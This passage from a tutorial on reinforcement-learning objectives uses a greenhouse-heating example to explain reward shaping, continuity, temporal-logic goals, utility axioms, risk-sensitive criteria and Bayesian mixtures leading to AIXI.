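Designers also add rewards to give an agent earlier feedback. Suppose the gardener uses a discount of 0.9 and adds a bonus of 0.3 for the first and second "warm" readings of every run, until the agent earns the main reward of 1. If the agent could control the readings, three "warm" mornings would be worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.38. Repeating "warm", "warm", "cold" forever would be worth about 2.10, so the agent would learn never to complete a run.

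Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer method in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each situation. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to γ times the new potential minus the old one. Their method uses states of the environment, but the calculation is the same if Φ depends on the history. Over n steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

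[γΦ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ[γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(hₙ) − Φ(hₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(hₙ) − Φ(h₀)

The γΦ(h₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(h₁) from the second, and so on for later brackets. The stepwise rewards that add up to a utility cancel in the same way, but only without a discount. Here the factor γ in front of each new potential lets the terms cancel even with a discount.

If the interaction never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, γⁿΦ(hₙ) shrinks to 0. The remaining term, −Φ(h₀), is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. If an episode can end, the designer should set the final potential to 0. Otherwise, the leftover term could add more reward for some endings than others.

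For the gardener's goal, the potential can be 0 with no current run, 0.3 after one "warm" reading, 0.6 after two, and 0 once the agent has received its reward. Three "warm" readings in a row then give rewards of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.4, including the main reward of 1. Their discounted sum is 0.27 + 0.216 + 0.324 = 0.81, the same as the discounted value of the main reward alone. If the second reading is "cold" instead, the agent loses 0.3, which at a discount of 0.9 cancels the 0.27 it gained the day before, so it gains nothing by starting runs and breaking them off.

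### Goals that no finite history settles

Some rules for adding up rewards leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can press a button at any step. The first press, at step t, gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and nothing else gives any reward. Pressing at step 2 is worth 0.5, and pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next one would be better, but never pressing is worth 0.

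The rewards are almost the same as in Lattimore and Hutter's example, where the agent with the rolling horizon kept changing its plan. Here the agent's preferences are consistent, but no plan is best. The agent can still find a plan that is good enough, because any press from step 100 onwards comes within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. The first n steps of an infinite history can continue in many ways, and these continuations have a highest and a lowest possible utility. The function is continuous if, for every infinite history, both values approach that history's utility as n grows. Events in the very distant future can therefore make only a very small difference to utility.

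The button goal violates this condition on the history where the agent never presses. That history has a utility of 0, but after any number of steps without a press, the agent could still press later and get almost 1. A discount of 0.9 per step fixes this. After n steps without a press, no continuation can be worth more than 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0. The agent now does best by pressing on the fourth step, for a value of 0.9³ × 0.75 ≈ 0.547.

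Continuity guarantees a best policy if there are finitely many actions and percepts. For any margin of error, only a limited number of steps matter, so there are finitely many plans to compare, and one of them comes within that margin of the optimal value. Shrinking the margin gives a sequence of plans whose values approach the optimum. A subsequence of these plans converges to a single plan, agreeing with it for more and more steps, and continuity ensures that this limiting plan achieves the optimal value. Without continuity, the limit can be worse than the plans that approach it. For the undiscounted button, the plans might be to press at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on, but their limit is never to press, which earns no reward.

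Finite totals and discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous, but long-run averages generally are not. If pressing the button at step t gave a reward of 1 − 1/t at every later step, the average would have no best policy either. But continuity is sufficient, not necessary, so a goal without it may still have a best policy in a particular environment.

### Always, eventually, again and again

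Many everyday goals concern an unlimited future and mention no numbers. A gardener may want the bed never to freeze, or the seeds to sprout eventually. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to check whether systems behave correctly, can state such goals precisely. It combines statements about a single step with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three standard control problems into this logic. A pole on a cart should always stay up, a car in a valley should eventually reach the goal, and a swinging pendulum should eventually always stay up.

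"Eventually always warm" means that from some day on every reading is "warm", while "always eventually warm" means only that there will always be another "warm" reading. An infinite history has utility 1 if it satisfies such a goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the value of a policy is the probability that it satisfies the goal.

Small differences in the definitions can change the goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) builds goals as sequences of "now", "next" and "eventually", and measures each stage from the first time the agent completes the previous one. Suppose the goal is to get a "warm" reading eventually and another one next. The readings "warm", "cold", "warm", "warm" fail this goal because a "cold" reading follows the first "warm" one. In ordinary temporal logic, a designer can write a formula that accepts any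 two consecutive "warm" readings, including the last two here.

Noise can make these goals useless for choosing between policies. In the greenhouse, an agent that heats every day and an agent that always waits will both see a "warm" reading eventually with probability 1, and both will see it again and again. No policy can keep every reading "warm" forever, because even daily heating gives ten "warm" readings in a row only about 5% of the time. A three-day deadline distinguishes the two policies, because the probability of at least one "warm" reading in that time is 0.982 for heating and 0.713 for waiting.

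### Learning with a guarantee

An agent that does not know its environment also needs to learn how to achieve the goal. Researchers often ask for a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. The designer chooses a margin of error, ε, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. After a limited number of trials, the agent must have a policy within ε of the best one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The limit on trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

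Yang and colleagues prove that a goal in temporal logic has such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the history satisfies it. "Warm on the first two days" meets this condition. "Eventually warm" does not, because a "warm" reading could still follow any number of "cold" ones. "Always warm" also fails, since no finite run of "warm" readings can confirm it.

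Their explanation uses two environments. In each, the agent has two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end from which it can never return. Either action takes effect with only a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until something happens, the agent can do no better than guess. For any algorithm to keep the probability of failure at or below δ in both environments, the number of trials N must satisfy

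N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this means at least 161 trials if p = 0.01 and at least 1,609 if p = 0.001. As p approaches 0, the number grows without limit. The agent does not know p, so it can never be sure it has tried often enough. In tests of several published algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of trials needed for a 90% chance of a near-best policy rose steeply as p fell.

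A discount removes this difficulty by making very slow successes almost worthless. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, then with p = 0.001 the best policy has a value of only 0.0099, so an agent that chooses the wrong action is within 0.01 of the best.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that this holds generally. An agent can learn a goal with a PAC guarantee if the goal is continuous in the sense that Wyeth and Hutter require. Continuity means that, for any margin of error, events after a certain number of steps change the utility by no more than that margin, so the agent can solve a finite problem instead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, 66 steps are enough at γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 requires 917. A second theorem extends the guarantee to computing time for any goal whose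 utility a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. The results cover discounted reward machines, among other goals.

Both papers assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment. The negative result also applies to agents with partial observations, since full observation is a special case. The positive result should carry over if the goal depends only on actions and observations, because the 2023 proof already treats each history as a separate state. However, the number of states then becomes impractically large, since even the greenhouse has 4⁶⁶ histories of 66 steps, or more than 10³⁹.

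For a goal such as "again and again", Yang and colleagues suggest setting a deadline, accepting whatever accuracy the agent can establish in the time available, or supplying more information about the environment, such as a lower limit on its nonzero probabilities. The designer can also replace the goal with a discounted approximation. In one scheme covered by the 2023 result, a desired event gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁, while any other step gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ₂.

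For "warm again and again" with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.99, the approximation gives heating a value of about 0.97 and waiting about 0.84, whereas the original goal gave both a value of 1. The approximation is therefore a different goal, and probably a better one for the greenhouse, because it favours frequent "warm" readings. Moving γ₂ closer to 1 brings both values back towards 1. In general, as both discounts approach 1, the best policy for the approximation becomes the best one for the original goal, but the number of steps that matter grows without limit, and so does the number of trials needed for a guarantee.

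## Ranking chancy outcomes by expected reward

An agent in a stochastic environment chooses a policy, which can lead to many histories, some more probable than others. The designer therefore has to rank probability distributions over histories, not just individual histories.

Suppose the gardener can replace the heater with one that, over three days, gives three "warm" readings with probability 0.7 and none with probability 0.3. It averages 2.1 "warm" readings, compared with 2.22 for heating every day with the old one. A gardener who values every "warm" reading equally should keep the old heater. A second gardener values results by the square of the number of "warm" readings, so that none, one, two and three are worth 0, 1, 4 and 9. By this measure the old heater averages about 5.51 and the new one 6.3, so the second gardener should switch.

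The two gardeners rank all histories in the same order, because both think more "warm" readings are better. They disagree about the heaters because they differ on how much better three readings are than two. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, but preferences between lotteries do. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are histories. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and A and B can themselves be lotteries.

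### Four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to work out which preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing an average. Below, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The gardener must be able to compare the two heaters, but may judge them equally good.

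Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A gardener who prefers the old heater to the new one, the new one to no heater, and no heater to the old one violates this axiom. That gardener has no best choice, because they prefer some other option to whichever one they pick.

Under the independence axiom, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a power cut that would make all three readings "cold" with either heater. A gardener who prefers the old heater when the power is certain to stay on should still prefer it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify the axiom by imagining that the random outcome is already settled but nobody knows it yet. If the power is off, the choice of heater makes no difference, and if it is on, the gardener faces the original choice.

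The continuity axiom requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some probability p. Suppose the gardener can have two "warm" readings for certain, or gamble on getting either three or none. There should be a break-even chance of getting three that makes the gamble exactly as good as the certain result. It is 2/3 for the gardener who counts readings and 4/9 for the one who squares the count. A gardener who refused the gamble whenever there was any risk of getting none would violate the axiom, because no chance would be break-even.

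### From the axioms to an average

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)

u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

The second line defines a lottery's utility as the expected utility of its outcomes. The utility function is unique, except that one can multiply all utilities by the same positive number or add the same constant to them.

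The usual proof constructs the function by first assigning a utility of 1 to the best outcome, three "warm" readings, and 0 to the worst, no "warm" readings. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the best lottery is the one with the highest chance of the best outcome.

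For the gardener who counts readings, one and two "warm" readings have utilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Heating with the old heater is then as good as a chance of

0.405 × 1 + 0.427 × 2/3 + 0.150 × 1/3 ≈ 0.74

of getting three "warm" readings. The new heater offers a chance of 0.7, so the old one is better. For the gardener who squares the readings, the utilities are 1/9 and 4/9, the old heater is worth only 0.61, and the new one wins.

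A designer can also build caution into the utility. Suppose a third gardener values each further "warm" reading half as much as the previous one, so that one, two and three readings have utilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. The old heater is now worth 0.75 and the new one 0.61. This gardener prefers one "warm" reading for certain (0.5) to an even chance of two or none (0.375), although the average number of readings is the same.

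### When the utility is a sum of rewards

All three gardeners satisfy the four axioms, so a designer could always set the reward equal to the change in utility, but that reward may depend on the whole history. For the second gardener, the first "warm" reading adds 1 to utility, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so a reward function that depends only on the latest step cannot represent the goal. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which identifies the preferences that a Markov reward can represent.

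Their axiom compares the strength of preferences without using any numbers for utility. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount that C is better than D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). This is the same as saying that an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C, which refers only to preferences between lotteries. If one difference is γ times the other, the chances in the two lotteries are uneven instead.

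Let t be a single step, meaning one action and one observation, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that for each step t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

Putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), whatever the lotteries are. If γ(t) = 1, all the chances are 1/2, and it doesn't matter which of two equally likely histories has the extra step in front.

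The third gardener's preferences satisfy the axiom with γ = 1/2 for a "warm" reading and γ = 1 for a "cold" one. For example, one "warm" reading is worth 1/2 more than none. Putting another "warm" reading in front of both halves the difference to 1/4, and the same halving occurs for every other pair. The second gardener's preferences violate the axiom because no single γ fits every pair. One reading is worth 1 more than none, and an extra reading in front of both triples the difference to 4 − 1 = 3. Two readings are worth 3 more than one, but an extra reading in front of both raises the difference only to 9 − 4 = 5.

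Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference over distributions of finite histories satisfies all five axioms if and only if it ranks them by an expected utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. In words, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The reward depends only on the step, and so does the discount. The preference determines both, apart from the scale of the rewards.

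The proof takes only a few lines. The four classical axioms guarantee a utility function, and adding a constant sets the utility of the empty history to 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Then apply the fifth axiom to a history h and the empty history, which gives

[1/(1 + γ(t))] u(t·h) + 0 = [1/(1 + γ(t))] r(t) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] u(h)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) produces the formula. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so this difference is the same for any two histories. Rearranging that equality gives the fifth axiom.

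Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps yields

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

The third gardener's reward is 1/2 for a "warm" reading and 0 for a "cold" one, and each "warm" reading halves all later rewards. The readings "warm", "cold", "warm" therefore have a utility of 1/2 + 0 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as any other history with two "warm" readings.

The theorem implies that a designer who already has preferences between lotteries cannot choose the discount separately, because those preferences determine it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the reward and discount functions. The designer ranks the empty history, each single step and each step repeated twice, which makes nine short histories in the greenhouse. The algorithm then finds their break-even chances and calculates the discount as γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1. For the third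 gardener's "warm" readings, this is (3/4)/(1/2) − 1 = 1/2. The formula does not work for a step with a reward of 0, such as a "cold" reading. In that case the designer has to compare what happens when something valuable follows the step.

The theorem covers only finite histories, so policies that run forever require a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues compare such policies from some step onwards, as they do with running totals. Abel and Ho consider this approach natural but note that it is only one way to connect preferences over outcomes with preferences over policies.

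### Other axioms for the same formula

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a similar formula from seven axioms. He defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and assumes that these preferences do not depend on what happened before the starting state. He avoids comparing completed histories because they do not show every risk the agent took. For example, an agent may come close to a dangerous area without entering it, and its history will not show what it would have done inside.

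Four of Pitis's axioms are versions of the classical ones. Another makes two policies equally good in a given state if they produce the same behaviour from there. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its future plans the same way before and after it takes an action. The last axiom, horizon continuity, concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility must approach that of never switching.

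From these axioms, Pitis obtains a reward and a multiplier for each state and action. The multiplier must be positive but can exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. A gardener who thinks each "warm" reading is worth twice as much as the previous one needs a multiplier of 2, which Bowling and colleagues exclude. Some earlier economists also ruled out such multipliers, arguing that repeating the same step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many steps cannot be repeated forever, such as a particular pawn move in chess.

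Pitis also shows that a fixed discount can reverse the order of two plans. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths, and it can climb down but not up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the only rewards that give the best plans their correct values make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20. He proves that the reversal occurs at every fixed discount below 1.

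The agent would still find the best policy in this example. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action its correct value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. A fixed discount is therefore enough to identify the best policy, but it may rank the others incorrectly. This matters if the agent never finds the best policy, as is likely in a complicated environment.

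Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a single additional axiom, memorylessness. It requires that putting the same beginning in front of two lotteries never changes which one is better. They also show how stronger axioms simplify the utility:

| Added to the four classical axioms | Resulting utility |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) greater than 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
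| Additivity | r(t) + u(h), a plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Potential of the last state minus potential of the first |

Path-obliviousness means that only the starting and final states matter. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not diving or gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. The resulting utility has the same form as the extra rewards in undiscounted potential-based shaping.

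Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can exceed 1. They state this result for a discount of 0 as well, but their proof assumes a positive discount, and the equivalence fails at 0. After a step with a discount of 0, all continuations are equally good, whereas memorylessness requires the better one to remain better. A designer who uses a discount of 0 to end an episode therefore needs temporal γ-indifference rather than memorylessness.

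### A limit on average risk

Some common goals violate the axioms. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected reward among plans with an expected safety score of at least 0, and considers any plan that meets this limit better than any plan that does not. X, Y and Z are three possible plans:

| Plan | Expected reward | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 |
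| Even chance of X or Y | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of Z or Y | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Z is better than X because X fails the safety limit. By independence, Z should remain better after the designer mixes each plan evenly with Y. But Y is safe enough that both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing X has the higher reward, so the order reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

The goal also violates continuity. Because Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, continuity requires some gamble between Z and X to be exactly as good as Y. But any gamble with a chance of X has negative expected safety, which makes it worse than Y, and a gamble with no chance of X is just Z, which is better than Y.

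Having the agent maximize reward plus λ times the safety score still cannot make it choose the even mixture of X and Y, which was the best plan under the original goal. If λ is less than 1, the best plan is X, which violates the limit. If λ is greater than 1, the best plan is Y, which earns no reward. At λ = 1, X, Y and every mixture of the two are equally good.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) suggests penalizing each history by the amount it falls short of the limit. The average shortfall is 0 only if the agent is certain to meet the limit. This goal is an expected utility, but stricter than the original one. If X always has a safety score of −1, an even chance of X or Y has an average shortfall of 0.5, because a safe result in one run no longer makes up for a dangerous result in another. A designer who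 writes "expected safety of at least 0" should consider which goal they meant. For a robot that works near people, it's probably the stricter one.

### A penalty for variance

Designers who want predictable results sometimes maximize the mean of the return minus λ times its variance, a measure of how widely the return is spread. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and can then choose to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. The scores are

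Always choosing 1: 1.5 − 0.25λ

Choosing the opposite: 1

Choosing the opposite is better when λ is greater than 2. The agent then has to remember the first number, so no reward that ignores that number can make this policy the only optimal one. Bowling and colleagues describe this example without the specific numbers. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

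The extra memory lets the agent carry out the policy, but it does not turn the goal into an expected utility, because the goal also violates independence. With λ = 3, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each is mixed evenly with a certain total of 2, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. The second becomes a 1/4 chance of 1 and a 3/4 chance of 2, with a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 0.1875, so it scores about 1.19 and now ranks above the first.

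Choosing the opposite is also a strange thing to want. If the first number is 0, both policies end with a total of 1. If it is 1, the agent that chooses the opposite gives up an extra reward of 1 and gets only a more predictable total in return. The third gardener's utility is cautious too, but it always increases with the total. It assigns 0.625 to always choosing 1 and 0.5 to choosing the opposite. Most designers who want caution would do better with a utility of this kind.

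*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* claims that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, and cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the usual version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so switching preference violates independence. The claim about risk-sensitive goals is too broad, since the third gardener is averse to risk and satisfies the axiom. It does hold for goals like the variance penalty, where the value of one outcome depends on what else might have happened.

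Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. The distinction helps if the Allais choices are mistakes people would correct on reflection. It is less convincing if people understand the axiom and still want to avoid the regret of losing a guaranteed million.

### Goods that cannot be compared

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* also objects to completeness. Some philosophers believe that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure, and it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same units. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. But a reward function assigns a number to everything, so it cannot represent a goal that leaves two options uncompared.

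Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, which means judging two options equally good and which completeness allows, from having no preference. A small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. Suppose a gardener cannot choose between saving a rare orchid and growing fifty tomato plants. If the two were equally good, fifty-one tomato plants would be better than the orchid, so a gardener who still cannot choose is not indifferent between the original options.

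Another reply is to give up the completeness axiom. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without it. His utility function agrees with every preference the person has, but it also ranks the options they cannot compare, so an agent that maximizes it will choose between options the person has not ranked. Other researchers keep several rewards separate, such as an autonomous taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities with several dimensions. These can put safety first and use punctuality only to break ties, but they still rank every pair of options.

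Some gaps in a preference exist only because nobody has asked about them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if additivity holds, preferences over lotteries from one starting state determine all preferences over lotteries from any state the agent can reach, because the utility of the last part of a history is the utility of the whole minus that of the earlier part. This does not help with the orchid and the tomatoes, where the gardener has considered the question and has no answer. The agent in the greenhouse must still do one thing or the other, and a designer who writes a reward function decides in advance which. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that designers be aware of such decisions and consider other ways to describe goals, without giving up rewards.

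### Goals about the whole distribution

Ávila Pires and colleagues let the designer assign a value to the whole distribution of the return. That value could be, for example, the expected return, the probability that the return exceeds a threshold, or its average distance from a target. The agent tracks what they call its stock, which without a discount is a starting number plus all the rewards so far.

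Suppose the gardener wants exactly two "warm" readings in three days. The designer sets the starting stock to −2 and adds 1 for each "warm" reading. The agent tries to make the final stock as close to 0 as possible on average. Working backwards from the third day shows that the best policy is to heat on the first day. If that day's reading is "cold", the agent heats on both remaining days. If it is "warm", the agent waits on the second day, then heats on the third only if it still needs another "warm" reading.

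When the agent needs another "warm" reading on the second day, it waits because getting one early would mean having to avoid a third, and even an unheated bed gives a "warm" reading 34% of the time. If it still needs one on the last day, heating fails to produce it only 26% of the time. The best policy misses the target by 0.35 readings on average, compared with 0.59 for heating every day. With a starting stock of −1 or −3, the same method would aim for one or three readings. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to achieve various chosen scores in the video game Pong by changing its starting stock.

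This goal concerns a distribution, but it is still an expected utility. Without a discount, the designer can express it as an ordinary reward equal to the change in the stock's utility at each step. The second gardener's goal also becomes Markov in this way, because a reward function that depends on the stock can give 1, 3 and 5 for successive "warm" readings. With a discount, the method works only if rescaling the stock by the discount leaves the designer's preferences unchanged. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward based on the state and the stock can represent a goal that fails this condition or is not an expected utility.

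One such goal is to maximize conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. By this standard, a certain return of 0 is better than an even chance of −1 or 2, whose worst half averages −1. The order reverses if each option has a one-half chance of being replaced by a certain return of 2. The worst half of the first mixture still averages 0, but the second now returns −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half averages 0.5.

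The agent can still find a policy that maximizes it, using a method that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011. The designer picks a threshold b, and the agent maximizes

b − (average shortfall below b)/τ

where τ is the fraction of cases that count as the worst. For a fixed b, this is an expected utility. Trying different values of b and keeping the best result gives the highest possible conditional value-at-risk. Designers can also maximize the average of the best cases, which suits a search for new algorithms, where failures cost little and one excellent result is worth many poor ones.

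Under another goal, any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable. A certain return of 0 is better than a certain return of −1, but mixing each with a chance of −1 makes both equally unacceptable. The preference disappears rather than reverses, but this still violates independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that an agent can plan for this goal over a fixed number of steps without discounting, by calculating the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. They leave open whether this method can work for any goal that is not an expected utility when the interaction never ends and later rewards are discounted.

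## Acting without knowing which environment is the true one

So far, the greenhouse agent has known how often its heater works. Suppose the gardener replaces the heater with a second-hand one that may be strong or weak. Running a strong heater makes the bed warm with probability 0.8. Running a weak one lets in cold air, so the probability is only 0.2, which is worse than the 0.3 for waiting. The agent considers the two types equally likely, and its reward is still 1 for each "warm" reading.

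With the same thermometer as before, heating produces a "warm" reading with probability 0.74 if the heater is strong and 0.26 if it is weak. Waiting still produces a "warm" reading with probability 0.34. An agent that knew the heater's strength would heat every morning if it was strong and always wait if it was weak. This agent doesn't know the strength, so each policy has two values, one for each strength, and the agent needs a way to combine them.

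### Averaging the candidates

Let w(ν) be the prior weight of a candidate environment ν, meaning the probability the agent gives it before any experience. The mixture, ξ, averages the candidates with these weights:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The sum includes every candidate, and each term contains the probability of the whole sequence of percepts given the agent's actions. On the first morning, heating gives a "warm" reading with probability 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.50. Two mornings of heating give two "warm" readings with probability 0.5 × 0.74² + 0.5 × 0.26² ≈ 0.308. After a first "warm" reading, the chance of a second is therefore 0.308/0.50 ≈ 0.615.

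The mixture is thus itself an environment, because it gives the probability of each next percept after each history and action. It behaves exactly like a greenhouse where someone tosses a fair coin at the start and installs a strong or a weak heater depending on the result. The mixture's rule depends on the history although neither candidate's rule does, as in Van Roy's example of the coin with unknown bias.

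Because ξ is a single stochastic environment, the earlier definition of value applies to it without any change. The policy terms in the probability of a history are the same for every candidate, so averaging the candidates' probabilities averages the values too:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

For example, heating on three mornings yields 2.22 expected "warm" readings if the heater is strong and 0.78 if it is weak, so the value of this plan under the mixture is 1.50.

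### What the agent learns from two cold mornings

After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each candidate a new weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent's own actions do not count as evidence for either candidate. If the agent heats twice and reads "cold" both times, the weight on "strong" becomes

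0.26² / (0.26² + 0.74²) ≈ 0.110

| Readings after heating | Weight on "strong" | Chance of "warm" if the agent heats again |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One "cold" | 0.260 | 0.385 |
| Two "cold" | 0.110 | 0.313 |
| Three "cold" | 0.042 | 0.280 |

With one day left, the agent should heat if the weight on "strong" is above 1/6. It should therefore heat again after one "cold" reading but wait after two, because 0.313 is less than 0.34.

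With more days left, heating has a second benefit. Waiting has the same results with both heaters, so it teaches the agent nothing, whereas heating may show that the heater is better than it seemed. One "warm" reading and one "cold" reading after heating cancel out, so a "warm" reading after two "cold" ones would bring the weight back to 0.26 and make heating worthwhile again. Suppose two days remain after the two "cold" readings. The agent can heat today and then choose tomorrow's action according to the result, or it can wait on both days:

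Heat first: 0.313 + 0.313 × 0.385 + 0.687 × 0.34 ≈ 0.667

Wait twice: 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.680

The information is worth something, but too little to pay for a morning of heating. If three days remain, a "warm" reading leaves two days to profit from it. The best plan for those two days is then to heat, and to heat again only if the first reading is "warm", which is worth 0.385 + 0.385 × 0.50 + 0.615 × 0.34 ≈ 0.786. The comparison becomes

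Heat first: 0.313 + 0.313 × 0.786 + 0.687 × 0.68 ≈ 1.026

Wait three times: 1.020

The agent should now heat once more, although it expects fewer "warm" readings that morning than if it waited. By the same calculation, after three "cold" readings in a row, a fourth attempt is worthwhile only if at least 13 days are left.

The agent's reward function stays the same when it switches from heating to waiting, although an observer might conclude that its goal had changed. Only the weights and the number of remaining days are different. Over ten days, starting from even odds, the best policy has an expected return of about 5.14, compared with 5.00 for heating every day. An agent that knew from the start which heater it had would average 5.40, about a quarter of one "warm" reading more than the best policy without that knowledge.

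The best policy can still fail to recover from misleading readings. A strong heater produces two "cold" readings in a row about 7% of the time. If this happens with only two days left, the agent waits on both days, and no later observation corrects the mistake.

### AIXI's choice rule

Two candidates suit a greenhouse with two possible heaters, but Hutter wanted an agent that could cope with almost any environment. AIXI uses a mixture of every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approach from below, which includes all the environments that a program can simulate. The weight of each is

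w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. Simple explanations therefore start with more weight, but no explanation in the class starts with none.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the choice of an optimal agent in full. With ξ as the environment, it is

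aₜ₊₁ = argmax(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

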